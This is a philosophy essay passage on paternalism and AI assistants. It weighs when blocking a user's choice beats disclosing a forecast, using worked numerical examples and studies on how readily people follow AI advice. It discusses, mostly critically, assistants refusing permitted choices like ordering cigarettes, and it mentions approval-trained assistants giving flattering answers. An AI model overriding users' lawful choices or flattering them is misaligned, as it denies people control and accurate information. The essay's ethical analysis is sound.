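In her reply to one critic, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, Conly said she did not support private paternalists because they act without public input or expert review of their reasons, and so are too likely to make mistakes. She added that random people haranguing us for not eating broccoli would probably drive us crazy.

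Ruth's sister would make fewer mistakes with a good forecast. Experts could check the assistant's record, even if they never checked the sister's reasons. But the public would still have no input, and the harassment might be much worse, because the sister visits only on Sundays and an assistant could comment on every cigarette.

Conly also told Wertheimer that a large area lies between the state and the individual. The medical profession, for instance, makes rules for its members that greatly affect their patients. A company that makes an AI assistant is in a similar position. If it decides that the assistant should refuse to order cigarettes, the decision affects every user, and none of them voted for it. Conly would want voters to be able to remove the company's managers, but they couldn't, however accurate the company's forecasts were.

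### When does blocking pay?

A welfarist who is deciding whether to block a choice has to weigh the chance of preventing a harm against the chance of spoiling something good. Let *p* be the chance that the choice would harm the person, *h* the size of the harm, *g* what she would lose if the choice was in fact a good one, and *a* the cost to her of losing control of the decision. Blocking pays if

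*ph* − (1 − *p*)*g* > *a*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *h* is 10, *g* is 6 and *a* is 2. Then blocking produces a net gain if 10*p* − 6(1 − *p*) is more than 2, which is true whenever *p* is above 0.5. If a rough forecast puts *p* at 0.6, the expected gain is 3.6, or 1.6 after subtracting *a*. If a much better forecast puts *p* at 0.95, the expected gain is 9.2, or 7.2 after subtracting *a*.

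The gain from blocking a choice can never be greater than *h*, however good the forecast. If losing control of the decision reduces the person's welfare by 10 or more, as it might when she is choosing a husband, blocking doesn't make her better off even if the harm is certain.

Someone who believes in a weighty right to choose would require a larger gain. Suppose she adds 5 to the 2 that the person loses. She then needs a gain of more than 7, so she will interfere only if *p* is above about 0.81. She would therefore leave the person alone on the rough forecast but interfere on the better one. Feinberg treats the right to choose as a side constraint. If the choice is voluntary enough, he will not weigh the gain against the loss, so better prediction would not change his decision.

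Forecasts for individuals can also weaken the case for a ban. Suppose that, of 100 smokers, 60 would each avoid a harm of 10 by quitting and 40 would each lose 6, with a further loss of 2 for each person forced to stop. If nobody can tell the two groups apart, a ban produces a net gain of 160 (600 − 240 − 200). If an assistant could identify the 60, a rule that stopped only them would produce a net gain of 480 (600 − 120). Sunstein (2026), in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, argues along these lines that the welfarist case for coercion is stronger when all or most people are making a mistake, and that nudges often do better when people differ.

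But the rule for the 60 smokers would be hard to live under. A shopkeeper would have to refuse Ruth and then serve the man behind her. Turner's worry about marking people out would apply, as would Walker's point that people mind losing a choice that others keep. If being singled out harmed each of the 60 smokers by 8 instead of 2, the gain from the rule would be only 120, and the ban would be better.

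### Telling her or stopping her

The assistant could also just tell people the forecast. Suppose it tells 100 people that a choice has a 95 percent chance of harming them, and 75 heed it. Those 75 gain an average of 9.2 each, as much as if somebody had blocked them, but they keep control of the decision. The average gain over all 100 is 6.9. Blocking everyone would raise this by 2.3, to 9.2, but each person would lose 2 from losing control, leaving a net advantage of 0.3. If 80 people heeded the forecast, blocking would add only 1.84, which is less than the 2 each person would lose.

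Blocking the choice and disclosing the forecast break even when about 78 percent of people heed the forecast. With a perfect forecast, the break-even point would be 80 percent. Once forecasts are fairly good, improving them hardly affects whether to block or disclose, and the share of people who heed them matters much more. People also have more reason to listen to a forecaster that is nearly always right, so better forecasts may make blocking unnecessary even as they make it more attractive.

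Disclosing the forecast first would let the assistant block only the 25 people who ignore it, while the 75 who listen would avoid the harm without being blocked. But if everyone knows that the assistant will block those who refuse, the 75 have no real choice either, because they can only agree or be stopped.

The people who refuse may also know something that the assistant doesn't. A 95 percent chance of harm means that about 5 of 100 people would be right to go ahead. If all 5 refuse, and so do 20 who are mistaken, the chance of harm among those who refuse is 80 percent, and blocking them still does more good than harm. If only 10 refuse, including the same 5, the chance is 50 percent, and blocking them no longer does more good than harm. The better people are at recognizing when a forecast is wrong about them, the weaker the case for overriding those who reject it.

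Most of Conly's evidence that informing people fails is about general warnings. Ruth can't learn from the label on a cigarette packet how satisfied she herself would be at fifty. A personal forecast might work better.

An intervention might also work best for the people who need it least. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein 2024) describes research finding that calorie labels affected people with good self-control more than people who lacked it. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks showed a similar pattern, and people in a large sample would have paid about $1 on average to avoid seeing them. A label can therefore improve the average diet while making some of the people it was meant to help feel sad and ashamed.

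Forecasts would revive Arneson's complaint about fairness if good choosers heeded them more often than poor choosers did. Suppose half of the 100 people are good choosers, 95 percent of whom heed the forecast, and the other half are poor choosers, 55 percent of whom do. The overall rate is still 75 percent. Blocking would add 0.46 for each good chooser, less than the loss of 2 it causes, but 4.14 for each poor chooser, well above that loss. A welfarist would then want to disclose the forecast to good choosers and override the poor ones, which is the sort of policy that Voigt thinks insults people.

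### Do people follow an assistant's advice?

Evidence about advice gives some indication of how many people would heed a forecast. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Most talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the control group.

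When the model had personal information about the participants, 77.7 percent said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6 percent when it did not. People weren't much more cautious when more was at stake, and more than 60 percent said they had followed the advice even when it was hard to reverse or had serious consequences.

These figures happen to be close to the break-even point in the invented example, but they probably overstate how many people would heed an unwelcome forecast. The participants had chosen what to discuss and were willing to talk about it, and much of the advice may have been to do something they already half wanted. They also reported their own behaviour, and some may have wanted to please the researchers. Ruth, by contrast, hasn't asked for advice, and she would have to give up something she likes.

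Following the advice didn't make people noticeably better off than talking about hobbies did. Those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group straight after the conversation, and there was no clear difference two to three weeks later. People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but the same was true in the control group, where the advice was about hobbies. Perhaps those who were ready to change something in their lives were more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

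The follow-up came only a few weeks after the conversation, so the trial could have missed the benefits of a new career or a better diet. It also tested advice from a general assistant rather than accurate forecasts. But it doesn't support overriding the quarter of participants who didn't follow the advice. Getting people to follow an assistant's recommendations is useful to a welfarist only if the recommendations are good for them.

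The trial also raises a doubt about disclosure. Disclosing the forecast to Ruth is meant to leave the decision to her, but it does so only if she thinks about what she hears. If people follow an assistant almost as readily when a great deal is at stake, some of them may be letting it decide. But they don't seem to follow it blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when the system justified it badly. So an assistant that gave Ruth its reasons along with the number would make it easier for her to reject a bad forecast.

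### People who hand over the decision

Some users go much further than asking for advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude, using software that let them find patterns without reading individual conversations. They looked for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgments, or lead her to act against her values.

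Some users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word and tell them when to send them, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Others asked its permission for everyday decisions and told it that it knew better than they did. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Problems were more frequent when people discussed relationships and how to live.

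Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". Yet in their feedback, users approved of conversations with a moderate or severe risk more often than of other conversations. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this may show a conflict between what people like at the time and what is good for them later, or that many people want to defer. They mostly measured what could go wrong, because they could seldom see what users did afterwards.

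Users who choose to have an assistant write their messages are a difficult case for both sides. A welfarist might want the assistant to stop so that these users learn to speak for themselves, but refusing for their own good may itself be paternalistic. Sunstein thinks we should generally respect a person's wish not to make a choice, such as which pension plan to take. Feinberg would presumably agree, provided that the wish was voluntary enough.

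A good pension, though, pays out just as well if an expert picks it, whereas someone who falls in love with a letter that Claude wrote may be disappointed by the man who sent it. With the letter, as with Ruth's birthday present for her sister, it matters who did the choosing. In a related distinction, Sharma and colleagues don't regard deferring to an assistant as harmful in itself, any more than it harms a sailor to use satellite navigation and forget how to steer by the stars. They think it becomes harmful if the user ends up with false beliefs or acts in ways that don't fit her values.

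### Should assistants look after people's wellbeing?

Sunstein expects choice engines to help people who pay too little attention to the future, such as a driver who won't spend $800 more on a car that would save her $8,000 in fuel. A choice engine might list some cars that suit her, or mark one as the best. A moderately paternalistic one might ask whether she was sure and make her click several times to choose the less efficient car. A highly paternalistic one might not let her choose it.

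He wants people to keep considerable freedom because their tastes differ so much. But he calls freedom of choice "only a presumption", which can give way if people's mistakes are common and the harm to their future selves is large. This is close to Conly's view, except that he starts from a preference for leaving options open. On his view, the presumption might give way more often as a choice engine got better at identifying mistakes.

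Sunstein's main worries are about the engines and their designers. An engine might have too little information about a person's tastes, or be biased. Its designers might care more about her money than her welfare. When Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a guide to manipulating people into buying an expensive car, it gave him ten techniques and some remarks about ethics that a dishonest dealer could ignore. Accuracy does not remove this danger, because a company that can predict exactly what will make Ruth happy can probably also predict what will make her buy things she will regret. Better prediction may therefore strengthen the case for protecting users from companies as much as from themselves.

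Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want AI companies to offer at least one mode that aims at a user's long-term wellbeing instead of her immediate approval. Companies usually train assistants on people's judgments of which answer is better, which rewards pleasing answers. Someone who asks every night whether a silent boyfriend is just busy may get a comforting answer every time and take months to face the truth. In the proposed mode, the company would judge the assistant by later results, such as whether users regretted their decisions.

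They are anxious to avoid paternalism. The user would have to opt in, and she could choose whether the assistant carries out her instructions, thinks a problem through with her, or challenges her like a coach. It would explain its disagreements in terms of her goals and the evidence, and she could always overrule it. They compare such an assistant to a therapist, a mentor, and a parent who won't give a child sweets whenever he asks. The parent is a poor example, because a child can't overrule a parent. They also concede that opting in doesn't remove all paternalism, since how a company labels and presents the modes can steer people towards one of them.

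In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) similarly want AI to help people flourish. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which a person authorizes an assistant to help her act on her deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines those goals or enforces them on her behalf. They would also let people choose an assistant that just follows instructions. Their position fits Darwall's view well, because the assistant's authority to guide a person comes from her and not from its knowledge of what is good for her.

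Consent becomes less clear when people change their minds. Suppose Leo, while calm, tells his assistant to freeze his bank card if he ever tries to buy the drug. A month later he tries to buy it and orders the assistant to unfreeze the card. If the assistant refuses, it overrides what he wants now, and if it obeys, the arrangement fails at the only moment he needs it. Anderson and colleagues would let Leo overrule the assistant. A day's delay, agreed beforehand, might be a reasonable compromise, since it would give the craving time to pass but leave the final decision to Leo. Ruth has made no such arrangement, so under either proposal an assistant would have to order her cigarettes, though if she had asked for such advice, it could first tell her that she would be happier without them.
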